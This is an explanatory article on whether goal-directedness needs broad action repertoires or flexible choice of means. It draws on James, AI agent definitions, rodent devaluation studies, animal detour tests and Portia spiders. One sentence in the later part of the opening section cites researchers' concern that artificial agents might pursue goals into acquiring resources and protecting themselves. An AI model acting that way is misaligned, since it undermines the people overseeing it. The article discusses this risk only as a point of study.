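# Does having a goal require many possible actions, or only flexible choice of means?

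## What the question asks and the two answers

In the ordinary sense, to have a goal is to act in order to bring about some end. People describe each other, animals, and a growing number of computer programs as having goals. Writers in psychology, philosophy and computer science disagree about how much a thing must be able to do to have one. Some hold that a goal has to show up across many actions and circumstances. Others think the thing only has to reach the same end by a new route when the old one fails, even if it can do little else. The two groups disagree about chess programs, because a chess program changes its plan after every reply from its opponent but ignores everything off the board.

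The psychologist William James (1918) made a famous early case for flexibility in *The Principles of Psychology*, first published in 1890, by comparing iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card for ever and never pass round its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James wrote that with the lover "it is the end which is fixed, the path may be modified ...", whereas the filings' path is fixed and whether they arrive depends on accidents.

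James concluded from this that pursuing a future end and choosing the means to it are the mark of a mind. This is a stronger claim than saying they are the mark of a goal. Much recent work on artificial systems uses the test for goals and leaves the question of minds open.

The criterion sets no minimum number of means, and one of James's own examples involves very few. If acid is put on the right knee of a headless frog, the frog wipes it off with its right foot. If that foot is amputated, the stump moves about uselessly, and then many frogs pause and wipe the acid off with the left foot. Pflüger and Lewes, earlier writers whom James cites, took this as evidence of purpose, since the trigger of one gun barrel does not fire the other barrel when its own is empty. James reported the argument without endorsing it. He also saw a difficulty for his own test, because to an observer who sees only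 behaviour, a blink that clears a cinder from the eye looks as well suited to its end as a deliberate act does.

### Terms

An *agent* is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A *state* is one situation that the agent and its surroundings can be in, and the *state space* is the set of all states. The *action space* is the set of actions the agent can choose from at a given moment. A *policy* is the rule, learned or programmed, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Some policies are tables that a person wrote out in advance, and others are long calculations that run each time the agent chooses an action. This difference matters a good deal to the question.

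*Means-end reasoning* is choosing an action because of the outcome one expects from it. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), which uses self-driving cars as its running example, gives an engineering version in which the agent achieves a goal by anticipating how the environment will react to its actions and then picking a course that leads to success.

In machine learning, *reinforcement learning* is a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a number called the reward that scores the results, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. A *language model* is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making these predictions one after another. Developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, and they may connect it to tools such as a web browser so that it can act as well as write.

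### Two walkers in one maze

In their standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig (1995) contrasted two designs for an automated taxi. A *reflex agent* follows rules such as "if the car in front brakes, brake". A *goal-based agent* chooses a turning by combining a description of the destination with knowledge of what its own actions do. Both may turn left at a given junction, so an observer could not tell them apart from that turn alone.

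A small maze makes the point more exactly. It is a three-by-three grid with the centre filled in, which leaves a ring of eight squares. The start is the south-west corner and the exit is the north-east corner. A walker can step north, south, east or west, and a step into a wall leaves it where it was. One movable wall stands on the south side, just before the south-east corner, so the only way through is north, north, east, east. The first walker follows a stored list of those moves. The second has a map, tries out sequences of moves on it, and takes the shortest one that ends at the exit, which is also north, north, east, east. If each walker runs the maze a thousand times, their records of moves are identical.

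If the wall moves to the north side, just before the exit, the walker with the list goes north, north, east, and then steps into the wall. It stops one square short of the exit, much as the filings stop at the card. The planner, if its map is up to date, goes east, east, north, north and gets out. Both walkers still have the same four moves available.

So a perfect record of success does not settle whether a system has a goal. That depends on what the system would have done if the usual route had not worked, and a thousand successful runs in an unchanged maze contain no information about that. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds a formal definition on this kind of counterfactual, partly to exclude things whose output is the best one only by accident. Failure does not settle the question either. A planner with an out-of-date map also walks into the wall, and we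 would naturally say that it had the goal but was wrong about the maze.

One shifted wall is still a weak test. The ring has eight places where a wall can stand between neighbouring squares, so a table with eight entries, one for each position, would match the planner every time. But a larger maze with forty such places, each with or without a wall, has 2<sup>40</sup> layouts, or about 1.1 trillion, which is too many to write out in a table. Russell and Norvig call an explicit table "out of the question" for driving, where a single camera delivers 50 megabytes a second. Both sides can therefore accept breadth as evidence, since varied tests let an observer tell a planner from a long list. This leaves open whether breadth is also part of what having a goal *is*.

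The second thing we can vary is the end itself. Russell and Norvig point out that a reflex taxi's rules for turning work for only one destination and would all have to be replaced to send it elsewhere, while a goal-based taxi needs only a new address. Psychologists test animals in both ways. A *detour test* blocks the direct route to something the animal wants, and *outcome devaluation* makes the outcome less desirable to see whether the animal stops working for it. An animal that keeps working for it is acting from *habit*, meaning that the situation triggers the behaviour whatever its outcome is now worth.

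Both walkers reach the exit because somebody wanted a machine that would. Reaching the exit is their *design objective*, which is what people built or trained a system to do well, or what evolution selected it to do. The walker with the stored list has a design objective but, judging by what happens when the wall moves, no goal of its own. Kenton and colleagues draw a similar distinction for programs trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is usually frozen once training ends, so it would carry on as before if its actions began to have different effects, although retraining with those effects would produce a different policy. They therefore count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy.

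Theorists who start from living things hold a stricter view. *A Matter of Time* (2026) warns against reducing goal-directedness to a target that a designer assigns, and locates it in an organism's tendency to maintain the conditions of its own continued existence. Neither the planner nor the list would meet that standard. But this view confuses where a goal came from with what it does now. A courier who gets an address from a dispatcher still has the goal of getting there during the ride. The planner's goal also came from someone else, and it still determines which way the planner turns.

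### Three meanings of breadth

Writers who say that goals need breadth often mean different things by "breadth". *Action breadth* is the number of different actions available, which would increase if the walkers could also jump or dig. *State breadth* is the number of different starting situations and disturbances from which a system still reaches its end. *Scope* is the range of settings in which the same end governs what the system does. The planner's scope, for example, depends on whether it does anything about the exit after somebody lifts it out of the maze.

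The sources differ in which of these they discuss. In the dispute over chess programs, the online essay *Chess bots do not have goals* bases its objection on scope, while one of its critics grants that the programs have goals and says that only their small action space makes them safe. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) requires something between state breadth and scope. It reserves the word "agentic" for systems in *open environments*, where the agent has to interpret observations and tools that no complete model of the task covers in advance. But it lists being goal-directed as a separate property, so by its own terms a system in a closed world could have a goal without being agentic.

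State breadth alone is clearly too weak a test for having a goal. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) discusses a proposal by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen that a system is goal-directed to the extent that it stays, despite disturbances, within the region from which it returns to its end point. By this test a ball in a bowl is goal-directed, because it rolls back to the bottom from anywhere inside the rim. One fix is to count only systems that stay far from physical equilibrium, as living bodies do. This excludes the ball, but also the paper's own subjects, simulated creatures that meet many of the classic criteria for goal-directedness and have no explicit energy supply.

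### The two answers at full strength

The best argument for breadth that does not simply appeal to intuition is about explanation. Daniel Dennett had allowed that one can treat even a thermostat as wanting the room to be warm. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett replied with a *unity condition*, under which a goal adds to an explanation only if no one simple mechanism accounts for every case. An animal, for example, seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sights and smells, and no single chemical or physiological account covers all and only those episodes. They have in common that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it, so the goal identifies a pattern that nothing else does.

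A defender of breadth can also argue that a system that faces very few circumstances has no particular goal, because nothing settles which candidate goal is the right one. In the eight-square maze, the exit is in the north-east corner, so "reach the exit" and "reach the north-east corner" predict exactly the same moves, as do any number of stranger goals. Each new circumstance rules out some of these candidates.

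Both arguments have some force, but neither shows that a goal requires many possible actions. Moving the exit removes the problem about corners and exits, and the planner can follow it with the same four moves. Bennett's condition requires varied behaviour, but four moves in different orders already produce many routes. His condition also has an awkward consequence for machines. A single search routine accounts for every route the planner takes, and an engineer can read that routine, but it would be odd if understanding it meant that the planner had no goal.

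On the flexibility answer, a system has a goal when it acts because of where the action leads, and would act differently if the action led elsewhere. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe goals as mental states that combine with knowledge of the world to guide behaviour. Their example is a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that stretching helps, and adds stretching to the routine. They suggest that this openness to new knowledge is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour, but they don't offer it as a definition. Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. They count it as an advantage that this definition works for a system whose only decision is a choice between two options, whereas a rival definition, based on how much an objective helps compress a description of the behaviour,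 does not, because there is nothing to compress.

Flexibility also requires at least two options. If a system can tell *S* situations apart and has *A* actions in each, it has *A<sup>S</sup>* possible policies. With only one action, as with the ball, there is one policy however many situations there are. With two actions and two situations there are four. Suppose an animal can see whether food is to its left or right. It can always go left, always go right, go away from the food or go towards it, and only the last policy gets it fed in both situations. Flexibility therefore needs a little action breadth and a little state breadth. It needs no scope beyond the setting in which the choice arises, and the two camps disagree mainly about whether having a goal requires that wider scope.

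The flexibility answer implies that very simple systems may have goals, and some readers will reject it for that reason. How much this matters depends on what the word "goal" is used for. Knowing a system's goal lets an observer predict where it will end up in an untried situation, which a stored list does not, but the prediction is reliable only within the system's scope. The range of possible actions matters more for judging risk. Kenton and colleagues worry about artificial agents whose pursuit of a goal goes wrong in conditions their designers did not foresee, or leads them to acquire resources and protect themselves. A system with only a handful of possible outputs gives little reason for that worry, whether or not it has a goal, because people can check every output beforehand. Abel and Ho distinguish goals from desires on the ground that a desire may never affect behaviour, so showing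 that a program has the goal of reaching the exit would not yet show that it wants to get out.

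## A rat pressing a lever

For the experiment's purposes, a rat in a conditioning box with one lever can either press it or not. If pressing brings food pellets, a hungry rat soon presses often. Edward Thorndike's law of effect, an early principle of learning theory, explains this without a goal. Each pellet strengthens a link between the surroundings and the movement, until the surroundings alone trigger the movement. On this account, the rat presses because of the pellets it has already received, not in order to get another. The rival explanation is that the rat has learned that pressing produces food, and presses because it wants food.

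Both explanations predict that the rat will press steadily as long as the pellets keep coming, so a record of its presses cannot distinguish between them. Psychologists test which is correct by changing how much the rat values the food.

### Spoiling the food

Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, describes the usual design for outcome devaluation. Rats first learn to press a lever for pellets. Then, without any lever pressing, the experimenter gives them pellets and injects them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. After some of these pairings, they refuse the pellets. A control group gets the same pellets and injections, but on separate days, so it still likes the pellets. Finally, all the rats get the lever back, and the experimenter counts their presses while no food arrives. Rats that were pressing for the pellets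 should now press less than the control group. If the box itself triggers the pressing, the two groups should press equally, even though the rats in one of them would refuse a pellet.

The test has to omit the food because a disgusting pellet would punish the rat for pressing, and punishment weakens habits too. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that even very well-practised pressing drops quickly once the devalued food follows it. Without food in the test, the rat never experiences a press followed by a bad pellet. It learned separately that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad, and it has a reason to stop only if it puts the two together. However, all rats press less once pressing stops producing food, so the evidence is always a difference between groups.

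Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, used a tighter control. Hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food and also received another kind that did not depend on pressing. The experimental group then acquired an aversion to the food it had earned, and the control group to the free food. Every rat had therefore come to dislike one of two familiar foods, and the groups differed only in whether pressing had produced it. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control group.

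In the second experiment the two foods alternated strictly within each session, which makes it unlikely that the rats had merely linked the lever with whatever food was around that day. The first experiment left that possibility open because the rats got the foods on separate days. Adams and Dickinson also checked that the two aversions were about equally strong by letting the rats learn to press again. The natural conclusion is that the rats knew which food the lever produced and pressed partly because they knew it.

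### How an action becomes a habit

Christopher Adams (1982) then varied the amount of training. Some rats made 100 rewarded presses before the food lost its value, and others made 500. In the test without food, the 100-press rats pressed less if their food had been spoiled, while the 500-press rats pressed just as much whether it had been spoiled or not. The 500-press rats were *overtrained*, meaning that they had kept practising long after they had mastered the task. They kept pressing even when they no longer wanted the food, so their pressing was a habit in the sense already defined. Both groups had the same single lever, so action breadth cannot explain why one group had a goal and the other a habit.

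Practice is not the whole explanation either. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, note that habits form without overtraining if the reward follows an interval schedule, in which a press is rewarded only after a varying delay, so pressing faster brings little extra reward. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of ten or eleven rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the rats trained for 8 days pressed less for a food they had just eaten freely for an hour. Long practice is unlikely to explain the insensitivity after two days, which suggests that some pressing is not goal-directed at first but becomes so later.

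A second lever also makes a difference, which could support the view that having a goal requires many possible actions. In work from the 1980s, Colwill and Rescorla found that rats that could choose between responses earning different foods stayed sensitive to each food's value despite extensive training. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) tested whether this was only because such rats encounter more kinds of food. They gave all their rats two foods in similar amounts, but some rats earned both, on two levers, while others earned one and got the other free. After long training, only the rats with two levers were still sensitive to devaluation.

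The same thing happens in children. In an experiment with 42 three- and four-year-olds, touching butterfly icons on a screen started cartoon clips. The children then watched one of the cartoons over and over. Those who had always had two icons to choose from in training later favoured the icon for the other cartoon, while those who had trained with one icon at a time touched both about equally.

So choice helps keep behaviour goal-directed. According to Dickinson, an animal pressing one lever at a steady high rate no longer finds out what happens when it doesn't press, and so loses track of what pressing does. On this account, a second lever helps because the animal sees what happens when it isn't pressing the first. Other arrangements can keep behaviour goal-directed with only one lever. Bouton and colleagues trained rats whose presses earned food only during a 30-second tone, and about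 half of the tones brought no food. After roughly 1,054 rewarded presses, more than twice as many as Adams's overtrained rats had made, their pressing was still goal-directed. When every tone brought at least one pellet, with the same total number of rewarded presses, pressing became a habit. Bouton thinks animals attend less to what they are doing once its result is predictable.

### Food that comes anyway

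Unlike devaluation, *contingency degradation* leaves the food's value unchanged and changes what pressing achieves. Mannella, Gurney and Baldassarre (2013) describe the standard procedure in *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the same food also starts to arrive without any pressing. The animal presses less, even though pressing still produces food.

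In *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior*, rats learned to press one lever for chocolate pellets and another for grain pellets, with about one press in twenty delivering a pellet. Then one flavour also began to arrive free, with a 5 per cent chance in each second that the rat did not press. Pressing the lever for that flavour once a second now produced no more pellets than sitting still, since the rat would get about 60 in a twenty-minute session either way. Pressing the other lever was still the only way to get the other flavour. Comparing the levers is necessary because free food might reduce pressing simply by filling the rat up, which would affect pressing on both.

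A rat's reason to press can be written as a product:

[P(food | press) − P(food | no press)] × V(food)

The bracketed term is how much pressing changes the chance of food, and V is what the food is worth to the rat now. Contingency degradation shrinks the bracketed term, to zero in the example with one press a second, and devaluation reduces V. A rat that presses to get food should press less in both cases, whereas habitual pressing depends on neither term.

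Balleine and Dezfouli accordingly define an action as goal-directed if it is sensitive both to changes in what it causes and to changes in the value of what it causes. Half of this standard would let in too much. Reflexes of the kind Pavlov studied, such as salivating at a signal for food, often weaken when the food loses its value. But they are insensitive to whether they have any effect on the food, so the animal is not performing them in order to get it. (Models of learning often treat goal-directed control as planning with a model of the environment, and habit as relying on values stored from past experience.)

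### From sensitivity to belief and desire

A familiar reading of the product above treats the bracket as what the rat believes about pressing and V as how much it desires the food. In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that this reading is legitimate only for behaviour that passes tests of this kind. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), they restate the condition as a need for experimental evidence that the action depends on a belief about its results interacting rationally with a desire for those results. Lever pressing can supply such evidence, but much behaviour that looks just as purposeful cannot.

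One of their examples is a pigeon that pecks at a small visual signal because food has reliably followed it. The experimenter then changes the setup so that any peck cancels the food. The pecking dies away because the signal is no longer followed by food. But once the pigeon stops, food follows the signal again, and the pecking comes back. The bird went through this cycle twice in forty trials.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff replied that such an animal might still be acting on a belief. Chicks in a similar experiment reached the food about 30 per cent of the time by approaching a bowl, even though moving away worked better, and occasional success might be enough to sustain the belief. Heyes and Dickinson answered that this does not fit the pigeon's cycle, because the pigeon starts pecking again after trials on which it did *not* peck and got food. Those trials are evidence against the belief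 that pecking produces food. I think this answer works for the pigeon, but it has less force against an animal that keeps approaching at a steady rate and is sometimes rewarded.

Allen and Bekoff's broader objection was that no experiment can test a belief on its own, because a failed prediction can always be blamed on some other assumption. Heyes and Dickinson accepted this and gave an example of how a test could mislead. An experimenter might make hungry rats thirsty, expect them to change how hard they work for sugar water, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the behaviour does not rest on a belief and a desire. Dickinson and Dawson had found that the rats' behaviour does change, but only if they have already had sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. A rat has to learn what sugar water is worth when it is thirsty before thirst can affect how hard it works.

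Allen and Bekoff also wanted to give more weight to an animal's natural history and ecology. But Heyes and Dickinson pointed out that natural selection can fit a simple reaction so well to an animal's usual surroundings that it looks rational there, and that only unusual arrangements show that it isn't. As with the moved wall, this seems right to me as a point about evidence, but an animal that fails the test may still have beliefs.

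Passing the test does not show that rats have beliefs like ours. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, holds that the belief and desire criteria carry some unnecessary theoretical assumptions. Heyes later used more cautious terms in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020), which describes "belief-like" and "desire-like" representations that define how probable and how valuable different states of the world are. Butterfill, in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that there are at least two kinds of purposive action and that no single model explains every case. The cautious version is enough for deciding whether the rat has a goal. Something in the rat tracks what pressing produces, something tracks what that is worth, and the two together control the pressing.

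### When devaluation fails

An animal that keeps pressing after devaluation has failed a test for having a goal, and researchers have often taken this as proof that it is acting from habit. Balleine and Dezfouli warn against this conclusion because the animal may be confused or forgetful. It may also still want the food. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue that this last possibility explains a series of puzzling results in people.

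In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys to earn two snacks, then eat one of the snacks until they were full of it. After one day's training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days' training they kept pressing as before, much like Adams's rats. Three later studies found no effect of the extra training. Pool's and Gera's teams, who ran two of these studies, reported that most people in both groups had hardly adjusted their pressing, and concluded that the task creates habits within a day. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they didn't have to eat it during the test and might have wanted it for later.

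So they replaced the snacks with money. Their 107 students pressed keys when abstract images appeared, and earned pictures of diamonds or gold bars that added equally to a payment of up to 15 euros. Fifty-five students practiced for two blocks on one day, and 52 practiced for twelve blocks over three days. The students then read that one of the two rewards would now reduce their money. In the test, they could press as before, but no rewards appeared.

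Both groups pressed the key for the spoiled reward much less, and the amount of training made no significant difference to the size of the drop. In a statistical sorting of the students, 71 adjusted strongly and 36 adjusted less. The strong adjusters made up 77 per cent of those with three days' training and 56 per cent of those with one, the opposite of what one would expect if practice were producing habits. Some of the 36 never pressed for the spoiled reward during the test, but were classed as insensitive because they had pressed so little beforehand that their scores could hardly change.

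The students' ratings support the explanation. The more a student preferred the good reward to the spoiled one, the more their pressing changed, with a correlation of 0.32. The equivalent correlations in the two snack studies were 0.20 for Pool's and 0.28 for Gera's. The drop in people's hunger did not predict the change in their pressing.

These correlations are modest, and the team had not preregistered the analyses that produced them, so I would not treat weak devaluation as the whole explanation. The team had also predicted that everyone would fall into a single goal-directed group, which didn't happen. No comparison group did the snack version, so the switch from food to money could account for some of the difference. So could the switch from eating to reading an announcement, which might encourage people to think about what they are doing. The team replies that the experiments that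 did find habits growing with practice also used instructions. Those experiments typically put people under time pressure, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think that people who can take their time will override a habit.

A weak devaluation can make a goal-directed action look like a habit, but not the reverse, so the criticism doesn't undermine the positive result from Adams and Dickinson. It applies more to the finding that overtrained rats act from habit. However, illness is a harsher treatment than a full stomach, and an experimenter can check whether the devaluation worked by offering each rat a pellet.

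### Stopping and finding another way

A rat can meet the two-part standard with one lever, so an action can count as goal-directed without a large repertoire around it. Someone who thinks goals require many possible actions could object that outside the test the rat can also groom, dig, explore and fight, and that perhaps only an animal with such a range could press a lever for a reason. The experiments do not rule this out, since nobody has run them on an animal that can only press. But Adams's overtrained rats had the same wide repertoire and failed the standard, so the number of things they could do does not explain how they differed from the moderately trained rats.

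The experiments don't test whether the rat can find another way to the same end when its usual way is blocked, which James cared about. Devaluation changes the value of the end, and contingency degradation changes whether the action still helps to reach it. In both cases the right response is to press less. Some versions of the devaluation test offer two actions, such as pressing a lever for pellets and pulling a chain for sugar water, and a rat that is tired of pellets will favour the chain. But it already knows how to pull the chain, and the chain gets it something else. In terms of James's example, devaluation is like cooling Romeo's feelings for Juliet and watching whether he still walks towards her, with no wall between them.

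The two abilities may well be separate. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite work by Du and Haith suggesting that choosing and preparing a response becomes habitual more easily than starting it. If so, an animal might manage to stop a useless action and still be slow to replace it with a better one. A detour test measures replacement directly, because the animal still wants the same thing but can no longer get it in the usual way.

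## Animals that go round a barrier

In 1901 the British philosopher L. T. Hobhouse published tests on dogs that could see their owner through a window but had to go round by the door to reach him. At about the same time, Thorndike put chickens and fish behind wire or glass that blocked their shortest way forward. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (*The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, 2017) count at least 127 later studies of this kind, on at least 96 species. They report that both men concluded that inborn mechanisms could not fully explain how some animals succeeded, because those mechanisms would have sent the animals straight at what they saw.

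This conclusion leaves room for luck. An animal might blunder round the barrier once, get the food, and then repeat whatever it did. Thorndike thought cats and dogs in general learned roughly this way. He shut them in cages that opened when they pulled or pressed the right part, and concluded that they only linked impulses to what they perceived. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler objected in *The Mentality of Apes* that these animals often saw only one end of the mechanism, so intelligence could not have helped them. In his own basic test, the animal could see the food, the obstacle and every way round it. He thought success here could show that the animal had grasped the whole route before setting off.

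Köhler's chimpanzees got round obstacles so easily that he learned little from watching them. A girl of fifteen months, who had been walking for only a few weeks, first pushed against the partition between her and an attractive object. Then she looked slowly along the blind alley she was standing in, laughed, and trotted round. Hens did much worse. Most rushed up and down the wire, and although some got round when Köhler shortened the detour, none managed a route that began by leading away from the food. (Later researchers have had good results from chicks only a few days old, so this isn't a fixed limit of the species.)

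### Food in plain sight

Köhler tested a dog standing behind a wire fence. When he threw food over the fence so that it landed some distance away, she ran round to it at once in a wide curve. When he dropped the food just outside the wire, she stayed where she was, pushing her nose against the fence. She had just made the same detour, so she must have known the way. Köhler suggested that the nearness and smell of the food had kept her from thinking of going round.

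Psychologists now usually attribute such failures to weak *inhibition*, the ability to hold back a strong first response. On this view, the animal knows the way round, but the sight of the food keeps drawing it straight ahead. This would explain why distance helps dogs, chickens, toads, monkeys and human infants, and why many species go round an opaque barrier more easily than a transparent one of the same shape.

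But an animal that has never met glass may not know that it can't walk through glass. To separate this from weak inhibition, experimenters can first train the animal on an opaque barrier and then swap in a clear one. Juszczak and Miller (2016) did this with mice in *Detour Behavior of Mice Trained with Transparent, Semitransparent and Opaque Barriers*. The mice had to swim round a V-shaped barrier to reach a platform where they could climb out of the water. Eleven had a clear barrier, eleven a striped one and twelve a white one. Only those with the clear barrier spent much extra time pressed against the part nearest the platform. But like them, the mice with the white barrier needed two days to improve reliably, perhaps because the barrier hid the platform.

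About two weeks later, all the mice faced the clear barrier. Those trained on the white one now started by swimming towards the visible platform, but they reached it as quickly as the others. The sight of the platform still attracted them, but it no longer kept them from using the route they knew. Brain damage in marmosets further separates knowing a way round from resisting the sight of the goal. Kabadayi and colleagues describe monkeys with damage to one part of the frontal cortex that did badly with a clear box until they had practised extensively with an opaque one. Monkeys with damage to a neighbouring part learned the opaque box but had trouble applying what they had learned to the clear one.

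Failure in a detour test is therefore weak evidence that an animal has no goal. Köhler's dog went round the barrier when the food was some way off, like James's Romeo, but stayed at the barrier when the food was just behind it, like his iron filings. It is more plausible that she wanted the food both times, and that wanting it at such short range made her worse at finding the way, than that she lost the goal when the food was closer.

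### Luck, practice and looking ahead

Success also needs checking, because an animal can get round a barrier by luck. Köhler thought an observer could recognise a real solution by its form. An animal that has solved the problem stops, turns, and runs the whole way in one smooth movement, whereas a lucky one zigzags until it happens to reach a spot from which the way is easy. His hens often did both in turn, fluttering about in confusion until they reached such a spot and then running smoothly from there. A smooth run is a useful clue, but it could also come from practice.

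Clark Hull, who explained learning through links between stimuli and responses, attributed going round a barrier entirely to practice. In his account, each bump against the barrier weakens the tendency to go straight ahead, until the tendency to go round is stronger. This predicts gradual improvement, which many studies have found. In *Companion Cats Show No Effect of Trial-and-Error Learning Compared to Dogs*, Shajid Pyari, Vékony and colleagues (2022) tested 53 cats and 38 small dogs three times each at a V-shaped mesh fence. The dogs got faster from trial to trial and tended to go round the side that had worked before, but the cats did neither.

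Practice can also turn a detour into a habit. Thorndike found that chickens that had taken a roundabout path about 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut he then opened, and dogs have made similar mistakes. Adams's overtrained rats behaved similarly. The strictest experiments therefore count only the first attempt.

Even on a first attempt, the animal may be following what it can see or smell from one step to the next. Köhler addressed this by hiding the food. He took a chimpanzee called Sultan into a room, threw a banana out of a high window, and closed the shutter. By the time Köhler turned round, Sultan was heading for the door, and Köhler found him outside, searching under the window. The dog from the fence passed a similar test. She jumped once at the closed window, paused, then ran out through the door to the yard. Köhler had not brought her in past the window, so she had no scent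 trail to follow beyond the door.

Hiding the goal does not rule out every simple explanation. Kabadayi and colleagues mention an experiment in which chicks saw a goal, turned their backs on it, and picked one of four compartments, two of which led to it. When other researchers gave the same task to robots with no stored map, 22 of 24 chose correctly, when about 12 would have by chance. Passing this test therefore doesn't require a mental picture of where the goal is, though the result doesn't show that chicks work like the robots.

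Changing the layout makes a fixed sequence of movements useless. Köhler hung a basket of food from a wire roof and set it swinging, so that it came within reach of a scaffold for only a moment at a time. A chimpanzee called Chica watched it, ran to the scaffold, and waited with her arms out. When Köhler made the basket swing towards a different place, the chimpanzees climbed there instead of to the place where they had succeeded before. In the mouse experiment, Juszczak and Miller eventually put the platform 56 centimetres beyond the barrier instead of against it. On the first trial, 29 of the 34 mice rounded the edge and swam directly to the new position instead of following the wall back to the old one.

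### Three paths to the same food

The best-known detour experiment on rats is in Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik's *"Insight" in Rats* (1930). Tolman believed that rats learn the layout of a maze, not just which way to turn at each point. Three alleys of different lengths led from the start to food, and the rats came to prefer the shortest, path 1. When a block closed only path 1, they went back and mostly took path 2, the next shortest.

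The experimenters then moved the block further along, to a stretch that paths 1 and 2 shared, so that only the long path 3 was open. A rat that met the block had to go back to the junction and choose again. If it had only a ranking of habits, with path 1 first and path 2 second, it would have tried path 2, which had often worked when path 1 was blocked. The rats tended to choose path 3 instead.

A map would explain this. Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011) simulated the experiment in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*. As the artificial rats explore, they build a network in which each unit stands for a place and links to the units for neighbouring places. A signal then spreads from the unit for the food, weakening with each link, and the rat moves in the direction from which the signal is strongest. A block in the shared stretch also stops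 the signal there, so the strongest signal at the junction comes along path 3. Forty simulated rats reproduced the preferences of the real ones. In a maze four times the size, a simpler version of the network lost the preference for path 3 because the signal faded before it reached the junction. The simulation shows that a map of this kind is enough to produce the behaviour, but not that rats have one.

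Hull (1934) gave a different explanation in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*. He argued that a rat begins to respond faintly to a familiar part of its route before it gets there, and that this anticipatory response helps to trigger the rat's tendency to take any path that leads to that part. The block frustrates the rat, and the frustration suppresses its tendency to take path 1. Path 2 shares the same anticipatory response, so the suppression spreads to path 2. Path 3 does not pass through the blocked stretch, so the tendency to take it should stay strong, and the rat should choose it.

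Hull's account predicts the same choice, so the experiment cannot refute it. But his account requires something in the rat to group path 1 with path 2 and leave out path 3, although all three lead to the same food, and a map of the maze would include that grouping. By this stage the two sides disagreed less than their vocabularies suggest. Hull offered his mechanism as one of the bases of insight and said that it predicted the "almost fluid flexibility" of mammals.

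A later maze gave Tolman more dramatic evidence, but other researchers failed to reproduce it. In 1946 he and two colleagues trained rats on a roundabout path to food, then blocked it and offered them 18 new paths radiating from a round table. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 36 per cent took the one that pointed to where the food had been. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* (Kim, 2022) describes later attempts to repeat the experiment. In 1947 Gentry, Brown and Kaplan found that no rats took the path pointing to the food, while 37.5 per cent took one of the two paths nearest the blocked one. Birch and Korn also failed to reproduce Tolman's result in 1958. Tolman's rats may simply have headed for a lamp that stood near the food.

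But people also do badly in this maze. In a virtual version from 2018, four of 20 people took the direct path when there was a lamp near the goal, and one of 20 did when the lighting was even. People can certainly learn layouts, so failures in this maze are better evidence about the maze than about rats' abilities. According to *Higher-Order Conditioning in the Spatial Domain*, a better test would require the animal to take a new route on its first attempt, without having earned food by those movements before, without a landmark it associates with the goal, and without being able to find the goal just by tracking its own turns and distances.

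In the wider dispute over whether rats use maps or habits, the evidence partly supports both sides. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, reviews experiments in which rats learn to find food in a cross-shaped maze and then start from the opposite arm. Some go to the same place and others make the same turn. Which kind of learning dominates depends on how long the rats have trained, what they can see around the maze, and how stressed they are, and the two kinds rely mainly on different parts of the brain. So no general answer about maps or habits will settle whether a particular rat has a goal. Even the choice of path 3 doesn't fully settle it, because nobody in that experiment spoiled the food to see whether the rat would still go round.

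### Spiders that walk away from their prey

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. In the wild, *Portia fimbriata* watches a spider in its web, then takes a long detour, often losing sight of the prey, and lowers itself on a thread from above. Nobody has counted the neurons in its brain, but estimates for much larger spiders are only in the tens of thousands.

In *Arthropod Intelligence?*, Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) describe a laboratory experiment on this behaviour by two of the team. A *Portia* spider stood on top of a tower from which it could see two boxes, one holding lures made from dead prey spiders and the other holding pieces of leaf of similar size. Both were too far away to reach by jumping, and there was water all around, which *Portia* avoids. To reach the prey, the spider had to climb down, walk directly away from it across a platform, and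 find the start of the correct walkway. The experimenters chose at random which box held the prey. Once the spider had left the tower, they removed the lures and the leaves, so the spider could not use them to find its way.

Of the 266 spiders that chose a walkway, 251 (94 per cent) took the correct one, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Each spider had one trial and had never seen the apparatus before. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* reports that all fifteen species of spider-eating jumping spider tested in tower experiments of this kind chose correctly more often than chance.

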